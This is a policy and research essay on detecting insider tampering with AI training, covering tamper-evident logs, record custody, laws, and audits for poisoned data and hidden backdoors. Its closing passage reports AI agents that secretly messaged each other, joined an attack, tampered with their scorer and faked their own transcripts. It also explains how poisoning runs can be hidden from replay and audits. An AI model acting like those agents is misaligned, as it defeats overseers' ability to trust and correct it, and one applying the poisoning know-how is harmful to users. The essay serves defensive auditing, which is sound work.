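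Lucid Computing has designed, but not yet built, a system that would limit each rack's outside connection to 125 megabytes per second. The company estimates that secretly training a model ten times larger than today's biggest would then take at least 350 times as many GPUs. It acknowledges that the protection is weaker for smaller models. At 125 megabytes per second, a 13-megabyte adapter would leave the rack in about a tenth of a second.

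### When the suspect is one employee

The treaty designs can tolerate such gaps because they are meant to catch much larger violations. Baker and colleagues consider the use of thousands of chips for several months. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* discusses the risk that a developer secretly uses 5% of its computing power, which would be enough for 178 three-hour runs a day in the example above.

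But a company looking for a rogue employee has advantages that a foreign inspector lacks. Cankaya assumes that a government and all its companies may be working together to cheat, and that the inspectors may be trying to steal their secrets. Much of the equipment is needed only because neither side trusts the other. A company owns the chips, may read the data on them, and can install monitoring software on every machine. It can also program its job scheduler, which assigns GPUs to tasks, to refuse any job without a log entry, and then compare each GPU's activity with its assigned job. The three-hour run is too small to notice in the cluster's total, but this comparison shows a rack that was busy with no job assigned to it.

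Moreau's best response would be to hide the training inside a legitimate job, for example by booking a rack for a ten-minute test and spending 21 seconds of it on the 250 examples. The GPU time used would then match the records. Someone would have to check what the job computed, by replaying it or running it on trusted hardware, and a company is unlikely to do this for thousands of small experiments. For very short runs, it has to rely mainly on encrypting the weights and on the gate. The same is true if Moreau takes the weights out of the building and trains them on rented GPUs.

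False alarms are also easier to settle inside a company than under a treaty. Cankaya warns that a treaty could collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a violation, and that a cheater could pass off violations as faults. A company can examine the machine and ask the engineer what the job was for.

A senior executive could order people to change the scheduler's records and let the file through the gate, so the company's advantages would no longer help. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programs and staff interviews as further ways to find undeclared training. They say the success of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, while the success of interviews depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected. Moreau can work alone, but an executive may need help from an engineer, a scheduler administrator and a gate administrator,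 any of whom could report the training.

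## Deciding who holds the records and who may open them

An engineer who wants to report an executive needs someone to report to, and that person needs records the executive can't take back. The company therefore has to decide who holds its training records, who may read them and who may delete them.

An organization can divide the powers to add, read and delete entries among different people and services. The training service needs to add entries but never to delete them. An investigator needs to read entries but should not be able to add them. If one administrator can do all three, Moreau can too with only that administrator's account.

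### Five possible holders

| Holder | Insiders it guards against | What it exposes | Who could lean on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | Engineers, researchers and AI agents | Full entries, to a few more employees | Senior executives, who set its budget and can dismiss its head |
| Board of directors | The same people, the security team and sometimes the chief executive | Full entries, to directors who may have other business interests | A founder who controls the votes; executives who prepare the board's papers |
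| Outside auditor | All employees, including executives, if it receives its copies automatically | Datasets and settings, to people who may also work for competitors | The company, which grants the access and may pay for the work |
| Regulator | The whole company | Trade secrets, to officials and anyone who breaks into their systems | Politicians, senior officials and lobbyists |
| The public | Anyone, if a reader can recognize the change | Everything published, to competitors and attackers too | The company, which chooses what to publish |

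The security team is the best reader in a case like Moreau's because it can open an entry within minutes and ask the engineer about it the same day. But its members are insiders too, so the log should record who opened which entry. Otherwise one of them could quietly look up which datasets get the lightest review.

Executives are the hardest to guard against because they can block access to records without breaking into anything. An executive could classify job 90112 as a confidential customer project and bar the security team from opening its entry. Every signature in the entry would still be valid. If the head of security objected, the executive could replace them.

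A board can dismiss an executive, but it learns about the company mostly from papers that executives wrote. A committee without executives would do better if it had its own technical adviser and copy of the log. An outside auditor doesn't fear for a job at the company, though it may fear losing the client. The auditor's contract could require it to tell the board, and perhaps a regulator, whenever the company cuts off its access. Copies of the log should also reach the auditor automatically, so no employee has to decide to send them.

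A regulator can demand records from a chief executive, but it may have its own reasons to want a loyal model. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, point out that the US bodies positioned to test frontier models all belong to the executive branch. That branch also awards the companies contracts, controls export licenses for chips and can bring antitrust cases. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. A company might make its model favor the government without being asked, because it could guess what would please its customer.

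Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own evaluator to test models for loyalty to anyone in the executive branch. That would help with records too, but congressional leaders and parties also have interests. Records are safer with two holders who answer to different people than with one, because someone who wants to suppress an entry has to persuade both.

Publication works for short documents that an ordinary reader can judge, such as the system prompts xAI publishes for its Grok models. Few outsiders could judge a list of fine-tuning runs, and competitors would learn a great deal from it.

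### Publishing an entry without revealing it

A company can fix the contents of an entry in public while keeping them secret. It does this with commitments. The finished entry for job 90112 has sixteen fields, from the change request to the served copy, and the company can seal them separately:

1. The logging program picks a random number for each field and hashes the field together with its number.
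2. It joins the sixteen hashes in a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
3. The company stores the fields and the random numbers.
4. In September, an auditor asks who approved the run. The company sends the two approvers' fields, their random numbers and, for each field, the four hashes needed to get from it to the root.
5. The auditor recalculates the root and compares it with the one published in March.

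If the roots match, Adeyemi's and Lindqvist's approvals are the ones the company sealed in March. The auditor learns nothing about the dataset or the learning rate. If an executive inserted a missing approval in August, the roots would no longer match.

The company can still refuse to open the entry or claim that it lost the random numbers. The rules should therefore treat a failure to open an entry as a finding against the company. Otherwise, losing the file will be the easiest way to hide a bad run.

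Outside copies make losing the file harder. The company can encrypt each entry, give copies to several holders and split the key among them with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The program picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x

The board receives f(1) = 10, the auditor f(2) = 13 and the security team f(3) = 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off the key at x = 0. One of them alone learns nothing. From the auditor's point, a slope of 4 would give a key of 5 and a slope of 5 would give a key of 3, and every other key is equally possible. (The real method uses very large numbers and keeps remainders after dividing by a prime.)

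An executive who controlled the security team could then neither open the entry alone nor stop the board and the auditor from opening it. But the company could have encrypted a false or blank entry, so the holders should open a few copies at random and check them against the published roots before they need to rely on one.

### What the number and timing of entries give away

The timing and number of entries in a sealed log can reveal trouble as well as hint at large projects. A burst of entries in the middle of the night, just after users complained about a model, suggests an emergency fix, and three weeks without entries suggest that the company has paused training.

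The padding that Mih suggests hides most of this if the company publishes once an hour and always includes the same number of entries, say 1,000, most of them dummies. Outsiders then learn only that the company made no more than 1,000 real entries in that hour. Each dummy is a commitment to the word "empty" and nobody can later open it as anything else, so an insider can't reserve one for a backdated run.

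Publishing hourly also makes the timing less precise, but it is still precise enough for the invented run. Lindqvist signed at 15:40 on March 3, and the job started at 08:00 the next day. If the approvals were in a root published at 16:00, the auditor can be sure they came before the run. An approval signed five minutes before the start might be in the same root as the run, and the auditor would then have to rely on the company's own clock to tell which came first.

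### Who can force the company to open it

Contracts give auditors whatever access the company agreed to. A board can order the company's staff to open an entry, as can a court, or a regulator if a law gives it that power. In the copyright case *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a US district court allowed the plaintiffs to inspect training data. Such an inspection is more reliable if the company committed to the data before the dispute, because it then can't prepare a cleaned-up version for the inspection. Most customers have no comparable right to inspect records.

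The person who opens the data also has to know what to look for. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that an inspector may search only for copied phrases. That search would miss paraphrases, translations, and text that a model can reproduce by joining fragments, even though none of the text's longer phrases appear in the training data.

### Why public summaries fall short

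Shen and colleagues identify three gaps between what data transparency laws are meant to achieve and what they actually achieve. Each gap matters to anyone who hopes public disclosure will expose an insider.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and the information it requires. California's AB 2013 requires companies that develop generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, and they may give the number of examples as a range. Moreau's 250 examples would not change such a summary. Shen and colleagues also describe a stronger kind of disclosure, in which people can ask whether a particular document is in the dataset. Someone could find one of the 250 this way only if they already had a copy of it. Even full access to the declared data would not show whether the company trained on other data.

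The enforcement gap is the difference between the duties a law sets out and those that someone enforces. Shen and colleagues use US food labels as an example because advocates of AI transparency often cite them as a model. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to a particular agency, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A company that admits to using copyrighted books may face a far more expensive lawsuit, so disclosing as little as possible can be rational.

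Even a complete and true disclosure can leave an impact gap, meaning that it may not change what anyone does. When US food makers had to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting was less risky than leaving it out. A company could similarly hide one odd training run among thousands of harmless entries. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else.

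The first responses to AB 2013 support their pessimism. OpenAI and Google posted brief, general descriptions. Anthropic gave more detail, though Shen and colleagues judge that none of the disclosures was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires two kinds of records that are easy to confuse. For the first kind, Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically while they operate, and Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months. If assistant-6.1 were part of such a system, the logs could help an investigator find when it gave a suspicious answer, but they would contain nothing about job 90112.

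The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years. It must cover the training methods, the origin and preparation of the data, and relevant changes the provider made over the system's lifetime. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document training and testing and to give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The European Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So the Commission can force a company to hand over its documentation, but that documentation describes in general terms how the company trained the model, and it doesn't have to list every run or include hashes.

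The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, is slightly closer to a tamper-evident record. Signatories promise to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after a model's release and to protect the documentation from unintended alterations. That protection would not cover changes a chief executive made deliberately. The code's safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, also requires signatories' security measures to address threats from insiders.

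California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The law leaves the method to the company. It also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, but an unauthorized modification of the weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Moreau's change, discovered before it hurt anyone, would probably not qualify.

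SB 53 requires a company that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted text for five years. It also requires large developers to run a channel for employees who work on safety risks to report dangers anonymously. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. None of these laws requires a company to log each training run in a form that outsiders can check for later changes.

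### What the companies do

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made their own commitments.

Anthropic is planning central records that would cover training, and it intends to have AI search them for signs of misconduct by people and by AI models. An AI system would then have access to the company's most sensitive records. That system should be able to read the records but not change them. Preferably, it should also not be descended from a model whose training it is checking, because the two could share a hidden loyalty.

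The public goal doesn't specify who could delete an entry or whether anyone outside the company would hold a copy, and Anthropic has removed some security details from the published roadmap. The full version goes to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors. Sharing it with them makes it harder for one executive to drop the plan unnoticed, but doesn't give them access to the records.

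Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of code changes and monitoring during training among its safeguards. Both could help expose an insider. The report separately claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds reviews before a model passes from research to use by staff, and again before its release. A training log would fit into both procedures. For example, a reviewer could refuse to pass a model until someone produced the entries for every run since its last review.

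The federal government has asked for controls too. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed under a voluntary White House accord from September to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, but it is not yet known whether these will cover records of training changes.

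### Evaluators inside the building

Embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company, now have the deepest access of any auditors. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give employee-like access to evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models. They would check "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. If Anthropic keeps the promise in full, their work would also cover records of training changes.

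Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the company. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

Under terms Anthropic announced in October, six METR employees receive access, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed scope of work. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. At both companies, access still depends on the company's consent, so an assessor who found an executive's unlogged run could report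 it but might not be invited back.

Readers also need a way to judge the assessors. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that redactions and limited staff time make full openness impossible. Training logs suit this approach better than most evidence about AI risk, because an assessor could publish how many entries it selected, how it selected them, and how many the company failed to open, without revealing any dataset.

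METR's October review of Anthropic shows how much depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

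Jurkovic and colleagues also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For a second review, published in November, Anthropic supplied its private report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. Both reviews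 assess arguments about risk rather than audit training records. To look for Moreau's change, an assessor would need the log, the data behind its entries and the right to choose which entries to open.

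## Searching recorded data and weights for harmful changes

Suppose the assessor gets all three, and the record is complete and true. Moreau added the 250 examples before the dataset was approved, so 7c90 includes them, both approvers signed for them, and every hash matches. The assessor must then work out from the data and the weights whether job 90112 did any harm.

### Looking for 250 documents

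Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, mostly on about 20 tokens per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They ran each combination of settings with three random seeds, training 72 models in total.

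A hundred documents weren't enough. With 250, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned documents mattered, and their share of the data hardly did. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so in the training data of the 13-billion-weight model their share was

250 × 1,680 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

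In a dataset the size of Instella's, with 7.1 trillion tokens, the 250 documents would make up one token in 17 million. If all documents in the dataset were equally long, someone who read a million at random would have about a 6% chance of seeing any of the 250. Nobody has tested whether 250 would still be enough in a dataset that large.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught a model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Moreau's examples would therefore probably work about as well in a much larger dataset.

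Moreau can best evade random replay by packing all the poisoned examples into one step, but this may weaken the backdoor. The researchers also found that when poisoned examples made up more of each batch, a model had to be trained on more of them before the backdoor worked. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behavior.

Gibberish is also a simple behavior to teach. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. More complicated behavior seems to take more data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, training a model to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase took fewer than 900 examples, while training it to be loyal to one politician took about 60,000. An insider who wants a subtle change may therefore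 have to leave much more data in the record.

An AI model can read data that people don't have time to read. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of several datasets by how concerning they looked. When 12.5% of a dataset was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. The count fell to three of five when 6.25% was poisoned, and to one of three at about 3%.

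That is encouraging, but each time two ordinary conversations, roughly 2% of them, also got the top rating. At that rate, the 1.28 million examples in the invented run would produce about 25,600 false alarms and at most 250 true ones. Invoices may look less suspicious than the general chats in this experiment, and the company could have a second model check the examples the first one flags, but a person would still need to read those that both models flag.

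### Data that look harmless

Even a perfect reader will miss examples that contain nothing suspicious. The panda experiment described earlier was a case of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In subliminal learning, a teacher model passes a preference to a student model through data that never mention it.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The teacher's love of pandas is a small shift away from those weights, and training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output, even numbers, moves the student partly in the same direction. In their experiments, the preference did not pass between models that had started from different weights.

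*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested on small models whether teacher and student must share a base model. When the two were copies of the same model, the student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every comparison model in 97% of runs for one model family and 86% for another. When they differed in starting weights, training data, size or design, this happened in 14% to 48% of runs, and the effect was much weaker. In the first family, a typical successful run raised the animal's probability by 35 percentage points with the same model, and by six points or less with a different one. The preference can therefore transfer without a shared base model, but sharing one makes the danger much greater.

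Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, but Tang and colleagues saw it when they trained all the weights of a small model. It can also depend on the system prompt. One of Nief and colleagues' student models mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. An auditor who doesn't know which prompt was used with the training examples could easily miss the effect when testing the model.

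This is why it helps to record which model wrote each example. In the invented entry, assistant-5 wrote 180,000 examples. A reviewer can check whether assistant-5 and assistant-6 share a base model and, if so, test assistant-5 for unwanted traits before approving the data. If somebody discovers a hidden preference in assistant-5 a year later, investigators can use the log to find every dataset it contributed to and every model trained on those datasets.

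Testing the teacher isn't enough. Tang and colleagues made teachers that had about the same preference but passed on very different amounts of it, depending on where the preference appeared in the teachers' own training documents. They conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires examining its training data too, which the company can do only if assistant-5 has its own complete entry. Forethought suggests special caution with data that a model generates midway through training, and would admit such data only after someone has tracked and vetted its origin.

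Filtering training data is a poor substitute for recording its provenance. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a hidden preference survived every data filter they tried and passed between different models. They call for combining provenance records with audits of whole datasets and finished models.

### Auditing a model without its earlier version

An auditor who has only the finished model must guess what to ask it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained the models not to admit to the behavior. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if one was right.

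Tools that let the agent look inside the model raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and hardly changed it on another. The agent did best with a tool that had a second AI model write many varied prompts. This tool worked best on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and the agent succeeded in more than 80% of those audits. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned their behavior from example conversations and had then been trained not to confess it by the stricter of two methods.

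Human auditors struggle as well. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which teams searched a model for the theme behind 52 hidden biases, and not all of them found it after tens of hours of work. In another exercise, auditors tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests, and they classified only one correctly. In tests, behavioral audits have also missed narrow secret loyalties.

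### Comparing the weights before and after

If the company has kept checkpoint a41f as well as 1e5b, the auditor can compare them and concentrate on what job 90112 changed. Full checkpoints take up a lot of storage, but this comparison needs only two.

One way is to subtract the old weights from the new ones. A matrix of weights turns input signals into output signals, so the difference

ΔW = W after − W before

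describes what the new model does differently with the same input. If the only number in ΔW that isn't zero is 0.6, and it connects the first input to the second output, the new model adds 0.6 to the second output whenever the first input is 1. A real fine-tuning run changes millions of numbers slightly, so the auditor uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to sort the changes into patterns:

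ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each *v* is an input pattern that the new model responds to differently, *u* is what the model adds in response, and σ is the strength of the response. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) take the four strongest patterns from each matrix they examine and translate each *u* into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of some lists.

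Kocher and colleagues compare outputs instead. They give both versions the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts, and each version scores every possible next token at every position. A program lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. The texts need not be related to the training. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score everywhere. Because the method uses only the scores, a company could let an outside auditor apply it without handing over the weights.

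In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) compare the models' internal activity on the same inputs. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the suspect model a little further on blatant examples of a suspected behavior, letting only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behavior picks it up faster than one that doesn't. The auditor has to guess the behavior, but examples on a related topic also worked.

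| Experiment | What the auditor had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversations with the finished model | An AI agent named the hidden behavior in 35.5% of audits |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The same, plus the best prompt-writing tool | 58.0% of audits |
| Kocher and colleagues | Output scores from both versions | Words related to at least a third of 52 hidden biases |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Weights of both versions, but neither the trigger nor the training data | A word naming the backdoor among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings |
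| Kassem and colleagues | Internal activity of both versions | The cause of the trained-in behavior, across ten test models |
| Kane and colleagues | The ability to fine-tune both versions, and an idea of the behavior | Seven models with hidden behaviors told apart from the original |

These results are not directly comparable because the models and measures of success differ. The agent in *AuditBench* had to name the behavior, whereas Petrowitsch and colleagues knew the word they were looking for and checked how high it ranked. A real auditor gets long lists and has to recognize the important word in them. Kane and colleagues say they haven't tested their method in a realistic audit. Still, I don't think the results in the table are close. None of the tools in *AuditBench* that looked inside a model compared it with its earlier version, and methods that compare the two versions seem promising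 enough to justify keeping both.

The log entry helps an auditor interpret the lists. Moreau's stated purpose was better answers about invoices and refunds, so an auditor would expect "invoice" and "refund" near the top, but not the name of one supplier. Petrowitsch and colleagues also show why an auditor needs a control. They trained comparison models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections were false alarms, because the harmless comparison models produced them too. An auditor with the full dataset can make a similar control by repeating job 90112 without the suspicious examples and comparing the results.

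Comparison can also reveal changes that nobody could find by reading the data. Kassem and colleagues' ten test models included cases of subliminal learning, in which the training examples look harmless but still shift the weights toward a trait.

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

No single method in Petrowitsch and colleagues' tests withstood every attempt to evade it, and cryptographers have a more general reason for doubt. Goldwasser and colleagues published a theorem on undetectable backdoors in 2022. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to auditors who hold all the weights. It makes two main assumptions:

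- One-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do and impractical to reverse.
- Indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is a way to scramble a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

The theorem applies to a model trained by any method and then scrambled in this way. It states that, under a further technical condition, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test can detect, even with full access to the weights. Someone who sees the backdoor in use can't work out how to trigger it with a new input. The paper also adapts the construction to language models, which is harder because text has no decimal places in which to hide a signal.

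Nobody has proved either assumption, and the paper leaves open whether a weaker tool than obfuscation would be enough. The theorem also covers only models that go through the scrambling step, which ordinary training doesn't include. A log entry for such a step would be alarming. If the attacker left it out of the log, an exact repeat of the recorded run would produce different weights from the released ones. The theorem therefore limits what an auditor can learn from the weights alone, which is another reason to record how they were produced. However, a repeat wouldn't expose poisoned examples in an approved dataset, because it would train on them again.

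### Searching again later

An insider has to choose the poisoned examples before the training run, while the company can keep inspecting the data and the model for years. Souly and colleagues see this as an advantage for defenders. The insider can't test an attack against detection methods that haven't been invented yet, but may be able to test it against the company's current filters and audits, which is why Forethought suggests that companies may need to restrict who knows how these work.

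Search methods have improved quickly enough that keeping old data and weights matters. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced a way to compare two models' internal activity, but it worked less well when researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Less than a year later, Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant words than the earlier method at every mixture they tried. A company that kept both versions of a model from 2025 could apply the newer method today. Zingg and colleagues doubt that published data and code help users much at present, but they accept that parts of a record with no current use may become useful later.

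Searching again requires the data and the weights themselves, not just their hashes.

An incident makes the search much easier because the auditor knows what to look for. Suppose a customer notices that assistant-6.1 keeps recommending the same supplier. A program can search all 1.28 million examples for the supplier's name in minutes, and the auditor can use the log to trace any matches to their source. If the name never appears, the auditor can examine the model that wrote the synthetic examples.

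Source addresses help in the same way with web data. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Once such a trick is public, a company with good records can list every document it took from those repositories and every model trained on them.

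Saved weights can also show when a behavior began. Suppose 32 training runs separate the current model from an old one that behaves properly. The auditor tests the model from the middle of the sequence. If that model favors the supplier, the change happened in the first half. Otherwise, it happened in the second. Each test halves the number of suspect runs, so five tests are enough to find the run that introduced the behavior (2⁵ = 32). The search requires a reliable test for the behavior, and it can go wrong if the behavior faded and came back.

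Finding the harmful training run doesn't undo what the model has already done. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent whose developer discovers its backdoor only after nine months. Companies and governments then have to treat everything they updated in that time as compromised. With saved weights, the developer could test each released version for the backdoor, and customers could first check the code that the affected versions wrote.

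## Which insider changes the records would expose

Moreau is invented, but companies have accused real employees of interfering with training or changing a chatbot's instructions without permission. The public accounts come mostly from the companies and leave a lot out, but they contain enough detail for us to work out which log entries would have helped.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, messages on the Chinese chat service WeChat alleged that an intern had sabotaged model training at a large technology company, disrupting more than 8,000 GPUs and causing tens of millions of dollars in losses. The next day, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a training project, according to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The company called the reported losses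 exaggerated and said the incident had not affected its commercial projects or its large language models.

ByteDance then sued the former intern. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company alleged the intern tampered with code in June and July out of anger over how it allocated resources. The intern repeatedly denied this.

According to a Chinese news report that Wu relays, the intern exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to insert destructive code into models that the company's teams shared. Training became unstable, and an internal machine learning team could not find the cause.

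If that report is right, the most useful entry would have been a hash of each shared model file, taken whenever a job loaded it. A hash of the training data would not have helped. An investigator could have compared the file hashes from the last stable run and the first unstable one and seen that a file had changed without a change request. That comparison takes minutes, but ByteDance dismissed the intern between one and three months after the alleged tampering began.

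Such entries would also help settle the damages. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million, while *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (Rogelberg, 2024) put the damage at $10 million in its headline. The company could add up the wasted GPU time from a list of the jobs that loaded an altered file.

### Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI let users read the prompt. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI removed the instruction once people pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved.

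The second change came three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. Newsday (2025) reports that xAI fixed the problem that day and explained it nearly two days after the change. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt that had bypassed its code review. It promised extra checks and began publishing Grok's prompts so the public could review every change.

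In both cases, a record of the prompt's hash and its approvals would have exposed the change as soon as it went live. A program comparing the live prompt with the last approved one could have raised an alarm at 3:15 a.m. instead of leaving users to notice. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck thought the May change was discovered only because a mistake made the answer appear far more often than intended. A change that affected only questions about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

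In July, an outside programmer used the published prompts to link a rightward shift in Grok's answers to instructions that xAI had added a day or two earlier. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that one instruction was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The New York Times later asked Grok 41 political questions under its various past prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by July 11 the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right. As far as anyone knows, xAI had authorized these changes. Musk had publicly promised to fix Grok after complaining that it was "parroting legacy media".

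But the published history was incomplete. After Grok praised Hitler in early July, xAI blamed an update to other code, which had brought back old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* notes that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the published history. xAI was copying its prompts to the public page by hand, and Willison suggested automating this. A hash of all the text that reached the model, including text added by other software, would have shown the difference at once.

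A prompt log also can't explain behavior that doesn't come from the prompt. Grok 4 began looking up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, although its prompt contained no instruction to do so, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Readers could see the line xAI added to the prompt to stop this, but an investigator would have needed the training records to find the cause.

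Few other companies offered even this much. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November 2025 that Anthropic published its chatbot's prompts and had promised to log changes to them, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no prompts for their frontier systems.

### Agents that worked on their own transcripts

In a July 2026 incident, the insiders were AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Many were looking for ways to fool or tamper with the program that scored them. They also researched how to fake, edit or delete the transcripts of their own work, and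 some of their faking techniques worked.

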